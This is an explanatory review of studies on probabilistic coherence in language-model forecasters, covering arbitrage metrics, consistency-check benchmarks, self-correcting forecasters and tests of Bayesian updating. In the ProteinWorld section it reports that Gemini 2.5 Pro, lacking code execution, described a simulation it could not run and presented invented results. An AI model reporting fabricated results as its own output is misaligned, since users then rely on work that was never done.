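Andrews and Sarkar's sample has 100 stock-days, with two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025. They asked each question in a separate session. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns and their dates, left out the company's name, and asked for a probability to four decimal places.

GPT-OSS-120B had an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021, about a fifth of a percentage point. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. This incoherence is small for most practical purposes, but rounding does not explain it, because rounding to four decimal places can produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

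GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average of the 15 models. Mistral Small 3.2, a small open model, had the highest, at 0.199. On a typical stock-day, at least one of its 14 probabilities would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. The other 13 models fell in between, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were all much newer than GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning setting, so some models may have reasoned much more than others before answering.

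The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while their arbitrage profit varied by a factor of about 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit and only 32 differed clearly in Brier score. One likely reason is that next-day stock returns are hard to predict, which leaves little room for one forecaster to be much more accurate than another. Coherence depends only on the models' answers, so market luck does not affect how they compare on it.

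The rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy should be treated with some caution, because several of the models had training data from after the dates in the sample, which may have improved their accuracy. This problem does not affect GPT-OSS-120B, which came out ten days before the first date.

### What makes the incoherence larger or smaller

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions and prompts, using only GPT-OSS-120B. They had chosen this model partly because early exploration suggested that it was unusually coherent, so these experiments start from a low level of incoherence.

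One set of experiments added events that link two stocks or several days. For two stocks, the researchers asked about the 14 events for each stock and all 16 combinations of their ranges. Including the combinations raised the average arbitrage profit by 0.0024, more than the model's entire profit in the standard test. But adding events can never lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new ones, so profits from event lists of different lengths are hard to compare.

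To remove this problem, the researchers compared lists of eight events, with four about one stock alone and four about both stocks. In the linked lists, the four joint events covered every way one single-stock event could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the dispersed lists, the joint events belonged to different single-stock events, so no such sum applied. The arbitrage profit was 0.001 higher for the linked lists, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.002. Linking the events added an equation that the model's answers often broke. It did not make the answers themselves worse, because the model answered each question without seeing the rest of the list.

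Other experiments kept the 14 events and changed the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Adds a count of how many past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tells the model to count them itself and then use its judgement | Much higher |
| Names the company | Slightly higher |
| Names the company and adds a news headline | Much higher |
| Asks about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
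| Asks about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Asks about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

A headline may be a good reason to change a forecast, but it does not justify incoherence, because the same headline accompanied all 14 questions. The two rows about counting may differ because a model that counts the returns afresh in every session can make a different mistake each time, whereas a count given in the prompt is the same for every question. Andrews and Sarkar do not test this explanation.

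Asking about all 14 events together reduced incoherence the most, leaving no more than rounding would produce. A model that sees every event can choose probabilities for the four ranges and add them to get the other ten. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently do this, so its incoherence across separate sessions comes from assigning slightly different probabilities to the same ranges each time, rather than from an inability to apply the axioms.

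The researchers also added one of seven short, irrelevant notes from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the notes clearly increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70% had an effect. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one that read "my gut says the probability is around 70%".

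The gut-feeling note is weaker evidence of incoherence than the others. It accompanied every question, so it supported a 70% chance of an event in one session and a 70% chance of the opposite in another. A forecaster who gave some weight to the person's opinion would raise both probabilities, and each answer would be reasonable given the information in that session. This reasoning does not apply to the coffee or the phone battery, which have no bearing on any of the events.

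### Is it only random variation?

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model with a coherent underlying forecast could still give incoherent answers by chance. If chance were the main cause of incoherence, averaging repeated answers would remove most of it. The arbitrage profit from the averaged answers, which measures their incoherence, is never more than the average profit from the individual answers.

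Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers per question from GPT-OSS-120B and found only a modest improvement. There was little randomness for averaging to remove, because 95% of the model's answers were identical across repetitions, even with a different random seed each time. They did not run this experiment on the other 14 models, so random variation may matter more for some of them.

Repeating the same prompt also doesn't show how much answers vary between wordings. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) took a subset of his test questions and asked each one in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". He also used newer models and questions outside finance, whereas Andrews and Sarkar's results all come from stock returns.

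His test uses the law of total probability. Suppose a news source is either careful or careless, and a model must judge which from the source's past reports. The model gives a 60% chance that the source is careful. It gives the source's latest claim a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. The chance that the claim is true must then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer for the claim with the value its other answers implied.

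He measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. If the model in the example had directly answered 80% instead of 74%, the gap would be 0.34.

To separate the effect of wording from lasting incoherence, Potash estimated how much each gap varied across the three wordings. He then averaged the three gaps and subtracted the variation that would remain by chance. The result, called the persistent gap, gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can be larger than the average gap.

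| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the implied ones by less than two percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would reduce them. A large part of Gemini's gaps remained under every wording. This persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The estimate for Opus was zero, but the uncertainty range extends to 0.14, so its persistent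 gap may not be smaller than GPT-6.1 Sol's.

Nearly all the models passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. They also had very small gaps when the prompt stated every number and the task was a calculation. The largest gaps appeared when the evidence was in words such as "usually" and the claim had several linked parts. On those items the gap averaged 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

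Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used 16,900. The models ran at different effort settings, but Potash also found no link between reasoning length and coherence when he compared the same model's answers to rewordings of one question.

Dragonevskiy offers a theoretical reason why answers might change with wording. Suppose a training text has two authors who disagree about a claim and write in different styles. A program that learns to continue the text as accurately as possible will use the style of a question to guess which author is likely to answer it. It might give the claim 70% in one style and 30% in the other, even though a user's choice of wording is no evidence about the claim. A bettor could then buy a ticket at 0.30, sell one at 0.70, and gain 0.40 whether or not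 the claim is true. More data would not help, because both probabilities are correct predictions of how the text continues.

In his own measurements of models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, probabilities were nearly coherent within one question format. Bets that combined different formats, or a statement and its negation, guaranteed a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The theorem explains only the disagreement between formats, so the failures on negation need another explanation.

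### Do models make the same errors as people?

Psychologists have documented incoherent probability judgments in people for decades. The best-known example is the conjunction fallacy, judging "A and B" more likely than A alone. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of a woman named Linda and rated "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller".

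Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of models with those of people. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England in 2025 and half about politics. The models had to reply with a number only. The researchers combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as these two:

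- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

In people, the first sum, which has two positive and two negative terms, averages close to zero, while the second, which has one more positive term than negative, averages above zero. Sums with two extra positive terms average about twice as far above zero. All four models showed the same pattern, and larger models had smaller errors.

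Pulling stated probabilities towards 50% would produce this pattern. Suppose the underlying probabilities are coherent, but each stated probability is 0.8 times the underlying one plus 0.1. If the underlying probabilities in the second sum are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the stated ones are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the sum is 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10 instead of zero. Each extra positive term adds another 0.10. In the first sum, the added 0.1s cancel.

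Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian Sampler explanation, in which a person estimates a probability by combining a few imagined or remembered cases with a prior expectation centred on 50%. The formula above corresponds to eight cases and a prior that counts as much as two more. They suggest that training to predict text may lead a model to do something similar. But a rival account, in which random noise corrupts the cases, fits their data about equally well. They also point out that a respondent who answered 50% to everything would deviate in a similar way, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that models and people share a mechanism.

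These averages can also hide incoherence, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Arbitrage profit doesn't have this weakness, because it is never negative.

Jev, a newer commercial model, shows a similar pattern. Its probabilities for three labels were too high on average. Li and colleagues also found that Jev gave "one label or the other" a probability 0.137 lower than the sum of its probabilities for the two labels. A pull towards 50% would produce errors in both of these directions.

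GPT-5 differed from people much more clearly. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) takes its human answers from an earlier study, in which participants judged Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances of winning various states shortly before the 2020 US election. In November 2025, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 was asked the same 78 questions 553 times, each time with instructions to answer as a person with the age, sex, education and home state of one participant.

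| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions judged more likely than at least one of their parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these judged more likely than both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunctions ("A or B") judged less likely than at least one of their parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average error in the sum for the two candidates in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |

GPT-5 was far more coherent than the participants, but it still broke the conjunction rule in almost one case in five. Its knowledge of the election result does not seem to explain this advantage, because its share of conjunction fallacies fell to 12.9% when the questions were about unnamed candidates in 2028.

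The correlation between conjunction and disjunction errors was 0.03 in people and 0.97 in GPT-5. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism produces both kinds of error, and they compare it to an early model of human judgement based on the mathematics of quantum theory. They acknowledge that GPT-5's high correlation may be an artefact of how rare its errors were.

Arithmetic could also explain the correlation. Suppose GPT-5 gives Trump a 90% chance of winning Missouri, 65% of winning Ohio and 70% of winning both. The 70% is at least 5 points too high, since winning both states can't be more likely than winning Ohio. If the model calculates the chance of winning at least one state by adding the first two numbers and subtracting the third, it gets 90 + 65 − 70 = 85%, which is 5 points below its figure for Missouri. Each conjunction error would create a disjunction error of the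 same size, so the two rates would be almost equal, as they were.

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) also found persistent differences between people and models in how likely they judged a conclusion to be, given an everyday premise. The human-like pattern that Zhu and Griffiths found in models from 2023 may therefore not hold for later ones, though the three studies used different tasks.

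The comparison with GPT-5 probably overstates how coherent the model would be across separate sessions. To imitate human memory, the researchers let it see its seven most recent questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 gave Biden's chance in Ohio after Trump's, it could still see the earlier answer and only had to subtract it from 100. The participants had a similar advantage, since they answered these questions in one block, and still made large errors. But GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared under conditions close to GPT-5's.

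## Can consistency checks judge a forecast before the outcome is known?

A forecaster's coherence can be measured before the outcome is known, because it depends only on the forecaster's own answers. A consistency check tests whether the forecaster's probabilities for a few related questions obey one rule of probability. A forecast about 2035 can't be scored for accuracy until 2035, but researchers hope that forecasters who pass these checks will also turn out to be accurate.

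In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) introduced consistency checks as a way to find mistakes in systems that no human is good enough to grade. If a model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage, at least one of these numbers is wrong, because a team can't win without getting past the group stage. Someone who knows nothing else about football can see this. The contradiction doesn't show which number is wrong or what the right one would be.

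"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" first applied such checks to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board doesn't change its value if it has no pawns and castling is impossible. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A system can therefore be superhuman overall and still make rare errors that a beginner could spot.

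Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a set of 380 forecasting questions and variants of them. They then counted the strong consistency violations, meaning those that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Requirement | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Different wordings get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
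| Monotonicity | Totals such as the number of people who have climbed Everest never fall over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule than on the other checks, and "Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" suggests that complex checks may keep exposing flaws as models improve. But the rates of strong violations aren't comparable across checks. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of 0.04 counts as a strong violation, while the negation check requires a gap of 0.20.

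### How the benchmark builds its questions

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a benchmark that scores all checks on a common scale. They started with yes-or-no questions. Some came from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and 242 of these passed a quality filter. GPT-4o wrote others from news articles published in July and August 2024, and the researchers used 1,000 of those to measure accuracy.

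GPT-4o also wrote the related questions. For example, it combined "Will the United States pass a law on AI in energy management before 2028?" and "Will Canada adopt a national AI policy before 2028?" into a question asking whether both would happen. A model scored possible pairs for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 best for each check. This avoided questions that combined unrelated topics, such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call rejected groups of questions that lacked the intended logical relation. The forecaster being tested then received each question separately.

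The benchmark has ten checks:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
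| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

### How the benchmark scores a violation

The arbitrage metric is again the profit a bettor could guarantee. The bettor in the linear program of Andrews and Sarkar trades at fixed prices, but Paleka and colleagues have the bettor trade with a market maker whose price moves with every purchase or sale. If the forecaster's probability is F and the bettor moves the price to p, the bettor gains:

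- ln(p / F) if the event happens
- ln((1 − p) / (1 − F)) if it does not

The bettor chooses the new prices, and the metric is the largest total gain the bettor can guarantee across the group of questions. The market maker cancels a bet on a conditional question if the condition fails.

Suppose a forecaster gives the US law a 40% chance, the Canadian policy 70%, and both together 60%. The 60% fails the "and" check because both together cannot be likelier than the US law alone. The bettor does best by moving the US law up to 50% and "both" down to 50%, leaving the Canadian policy at 70%.

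| Outcome | Gain on the US law | Gain on "both" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 | ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 | 0.041 |
| Only the US law passes | ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 | ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 | 0.446 |
| The US law does not pass | ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 | ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 | 0.041 |

The guaranteed profit is 0.041. A group of questions fails its check if the profit reaches 0.01. A forecaster would lose about 0.01 by giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

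Because the metric uses logarithms, it penalizes the same error more heavily near 0% and 100%. If a forecaster gives an event an 89% chance and its opposite a 1% chance, the total is also ten points off, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057, almost six times as large. The forecaster has in effect given the event both an 11% and a 1% chance of not happening, which is a much bigger disagreement than 50% against 60%.

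The frequentist metric allows for noise. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the future n times for each question and reports the share of simulations in which the event happens. Even if the simulator is coherent, the answers will differ slightly by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The metric divides the size of a violation by the amount of noise to expect. In the example above, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

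(0.6 − 0.4) / √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.29

The threshold for failure is 0.129, which corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster who runs 400 simulations. Small gaps therefore don't count as failures. But because the researchers chose 400 and applied it to every forecaster, the metric doesn't measure how much a particular model's answers vary from one session to the next.

### Do consistent forecasters turn out to be accurate?

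Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. They ran most models both with and without written reasoning, and tested each setup on 5,000 groups of questions, except o1-preview, which they tested on 500 because of its cost. Violations were common; on the questions from forecasting sites, for example, o1-mini failed the negation check 58% of the time and the consequence check 27% of the time.

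They then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score on questions whose outcomes were known. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. These are the correlations for the arbitrage metric, with a column showing whether a forecaster could pass by answering 50% to everything:

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions | Does a constant 50% pass? |
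|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

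The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. The frequentist metric gave higher overall correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

These figures come from only 14 forecasters for the first set and 12 for the second, and many of them are the same model with a different prompt. With 12 independent forecasters, a correlation of at least 0.58, positive or negative, would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so most of the news correlations could be coincidental. General ability also explains part of the pattern. Error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Under the arbitrage metric, ten consistency checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did.

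The researchers also prepared 3,000 groups of questions about unresolved events up to 2028. GPT-4o with written reasoning failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional checks in that set. Until the events resolve, nobody can test whether these failures accompany inaccurate forecasts.

### Passing the checks without knowing anything

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. For example, its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, it gives every paraphrase the same answer, and it never rates a conclusion as less likely than its premise. It fails the conditional check, which multiplies the probability of one event by the probability of a second given the first, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and it answers 0.5 for both happening. It fails the chained version for the same reason. It also fails the "but" check, which requires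 the probability of "A or B" to equal the probability of A plus the probability of "B but not A", because 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 and it answers 0.5 for "A or B".

On the news questions, the three checks that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50% are also the three with the highest correlations. This may be because unsure models often answer close to 50%, and a check that rewards this habit can't distinguish a cautious forecaster from a good one.

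Adding more checks does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a forecaster treats all the original events as independent coin tosses and works out the rest by arithmetic. It gives 50% to A, 50% to B given A, 25% to both and 75% to at least one. These answers satisfy all the arithmetic rules in the table but use no information about the world. To produce them, the forecaster has to recognise the logical form of each question, which current models can do easily. Paleka and colleagues expect that many different checks are hard to pass without a consistent picture of the world, but a consistent picture can be uninformative or false.

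### A forecaster that repairs itself

The bettor's most profitable prices are coherent. Paleka and colleagues used this to build ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects another forecaster's answers. Given a question, it writes a related one, such as the negation, gets the forecaster's probability for each, and returns the bettor's price for the original question. If the forecaster gives an event 90% and its negation 50%, the corrected probability of the event is 75%.

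The program can also run on its own corrected answers. Repetition helps because a single correction doesn't guarantee consistency. If three successive paraphrases get 50%, 60% and 70%, the program corrects the first using the second and the second using the third, and the results are about 55% and 65%. The cost rises quickly, however. Using all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question, and four levels of repetition would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o mini. The researchers therefore tried only a few checks. These are the results for GPT-4o mini on news questions, with violations given as average arbitrage profit:

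| Correction, applied four times | Negation violations | Conditional violations | All violations | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation almost eliminated negation violations but doubled conditional violations and made the forecasts less accurate. Fluri and colleagues found a milder trade-off in 2023. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, an increase of about five questions.

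The loss of accuracy is consistent with the theorem that every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens. The theorem concerns the total score for the whole group of questions, while the Brier scores in the table cover only the original ones. If the event in the example happens, lowering its probability from 90% to 75% makes the original forecast worse. Lowering the probability of its negation from 50% to 25% makes that forecast better, but the table does not include it.

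Correcting for expected evidence gave the best results. The Brier score was 0.173 and average violations were smaller on all ten checks, although the share of failed negation checks rose from 43% to 53%. Each round of this correction adds a new question related to the original, so the benefit may come from considering more evidence rather than from consistency itself. The researchers suggest a comparison with a model that thinks about the same related questions before answering, but they did not test this.

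### Do the checks avoid the faults of ordinary tests?

The usual alternative to waiting for outcomes is a backtest, which asks a model about past events that it supposedly knows nothing about. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of the benchmark's creators, describes several ways in which backtests can mislead.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher included the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the answer was settled by 2025 can deduce that it is "no". Researchers found flaws of this kind in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another. Search engines also leak information about later events. A search for "jan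 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Models may also know about events after their official training cutoff, or copy human forecasts that they find online.

Consistency checks on unresolved questions avoid the leaks because there is no outcome yet to leak. They also don't compare a model with human forecasters, so it can't appear to match them by copying their forecasts. But the evidence that consistency predicts accuracy comes from backtests, partly on news questions that a model wrote after the event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues say such questions, including those in the earlier benchmark, are often too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. The faults of backtesting therefore affect the case for treating consistency as a sign of accuracy, though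 not the measurement of consistency itself.

Both outcome-based scoring and consistency checks can miss some faults. In September 2024, a forecaster answering many questions about American politics in 2025 could have assumed that one candidate would win the presidential election. This gamble has about an even chance of producing an outstanding score, so a lucky gambler may rank first. Consistency checks would not expose the gamble, because a forecaster who is certain that one candidate will win can be perfectly coherent.

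Uninformative forecasts can also do well on both calibration and consistency. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope passes a consistency check because the probabilities add up to 100%. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, like any forecaster who states the base rate. A better-informed forecaster might give five favourites 10% each and the others about 0.5% each. If one of the favourites wins, this second forecast is more useful but less well calibrated.

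### The checks on a 2026 forecasting system

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied similar checks to GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, which could search the web. The 1,587 questions came from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting benchmark, and were all published between May and July 2026. For each one, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions about its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of increasingly broad events.

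GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but were typically off by about 22 percentage points. For the sets of alternatives, the total was typically off by about 47 points. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error by 76% for opposites but by only 21% for the sets, so random variation explains most of the error for opposites but little of it for the sets. Some of the disagreement may not strictly be incoherence, because GPT-5.1 searched separately for each question and could have found different evidence each time.

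The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts in a group along with GPT-5.1's reasoning and to revise them. The training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. They compared it with several simpler methods, including projection, which makes the smallest change that removes every violation:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations for opposites and alternatives | Change in violations for broader events |
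|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained reviser, no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained reviser, no access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, instructed to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Projection helps little because it adjusts inconsistent forecasts without identifying which one is wrong. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and projection made it wrong. The reasoning behind each forecast can help identify which one to change, and the reviser lost most of its gain in accuracy without that reasoning.

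In these results, more consistent forecasts were not always more accurate. Removing the reward for consistency left far more violations but did not clearly change the Brier score. When GPT-5.1 was instructed to reconcile its own forecasts, it removed every violation, but the forecasts became less accurate. They would have tied for first in a ranking based on consistency checks, yet they had the worst Brier score in the table.

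These methods all changed GPT-5.1's forecasts after it had made them, and most directly aimed to make the forecasts more consistent. The 2024 correlations came from forecasters that had not been adjusted to pass the checks. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had warned that consistency could stop correlating with accuracy once models were trained to be consistent, and they suggested having an adversary search for new checks that the trained model would fail.

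## Do models revise their probabilities as Bayes's rule requires?

A forecaster whose probabilities are coherent can still revise them incorrectly when new evidence arrives. Bayes's rule gives the probability that a hypothesis should have after the evidence is seen, called the posterior. The rule calculates the posterior from the prior, which is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and two likelihoods, which are the probabilities of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

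Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a 30% chance that a car's battery is failing. A warning light comes on for 80% of failing batteries and 20% of healthy ones.

- Chance that the light comes on: 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38
- Chance of a failing battery if the light is on: 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63
- Chance of a failing battery if the light is off: (0.30 × 0.2) / 0.62 = 0.06 / 0.62 = 0.10

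Working in odds gives the same answer more quickly. The prior odds of a failing battery are 3 to 7. The light is four times as likely to come on with a failing battery as with a sound one, so seeing it raises the odds to 12 to 7, which is a probability of 0.63.

Before looking at the light, the mechanic has a 38% chance of ending up at 0.63 and a 62% chance of ending up at 0.10. The weighted average is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, which is the prior. This is an example of the martingale property, which means that the probability an agent expects to hold in the future equals the probability it holds now. The mechanic can expect to change their mind, but if they expected their probability to end up higher or lower on average, they would already have a reason to change it. The "expected evidence" check in the benchmark by Paleka and colleagues tests the same equation.

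Papers on whether models are "Bayesian" test at least three different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Some test whether a model can calculate the right posterior when the prompt supplies the numbers. Others test whether the model's own prior, likelihoods and posterior satisfy Bayes's rule, whether or not they are accurate. A third group tests whether a model that learns from examples in its prompt makes the predictions that Bayesian inference would make.

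### Can models calculate a posterior from given numbers?

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes a test called ProteinWorld, in which a model must identify a fictional protein from the results of experiments. The test has five worlds, each with eight possible proteins and six experiments. The prompt gives the prior probability of each protein and the exact distribution of its properties. Because the names and numbers are new, the model can't recall an answer.

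A smaller example has four equally likely proteins and one measurement, of −1.4657. The table shows the posteriors from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from 2026:

| Protein | Gemma without reasoning mode | Gemma with reasoning mode | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.357 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Thalassogen | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cryovitin | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

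Without reasoning mode, Gemma picked the right protein but gave it odds of less than 2 to 1, when the correct odds were about 29 to 1. All five models in the main test went wrong after only a few experiments when reasoning mode was off. Their probability for the true protein ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of a program that applied Bayes's rule and chose its own experiments. With reasoning mode on, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior however many experiments they had seen. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off when the model ran out of tokens. These models also used thousands of tokens rechecking results that were correct.

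Reasoning was not enough in a harder version, where no formula gives the likelihoods and the practical method is to simulate many random cases. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, on this version:

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and Python | Near-exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10% | 55% | 37% | 36% |
| Somatoplexin | 85% | 0% | 27% | 26% |
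| Glycorectin | 1% | 45% | 21% | 22% |
| Luminase | 4% | 0% | 15% | 16% |

When Gemini could only reason, it correctly concluded that it needed a simulation, described one it could not run, and reported invented results. When the instructions ruled out simulation, it used rough approximations and gave two proteins a probability of zero. This is a serious error because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by a likelihood, so no later evidence can raise a probability from zero. With access to Python, Gemini wrote and ran a correct simulation with a million samples per protein. Not every model invents output, since Gemma recognised that it could not run code.

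In many real problems, the likelihoods aren't given. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, for 1,084 probabilities about a poker opponent's hand. Its answers were closer to a calculation that used only the cards than to one that also used the opponent's actions, which suggests that it gave those actions too little weight. However, the difference was only 0.014 on a scale with a maximum of about 1.

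Even a correct posterior may not lead to a correct prediction. In *BayesBench*, Samanta (2026) tested seven models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The paper reports that larger models were better at inferring a hidden variable from evidence that accumulated over a conversation, and sometimes matched the exact posterior, but predictions of the outcome that depended on that variable did not reliably improve with size.

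### Do a model's own numbers fit together?

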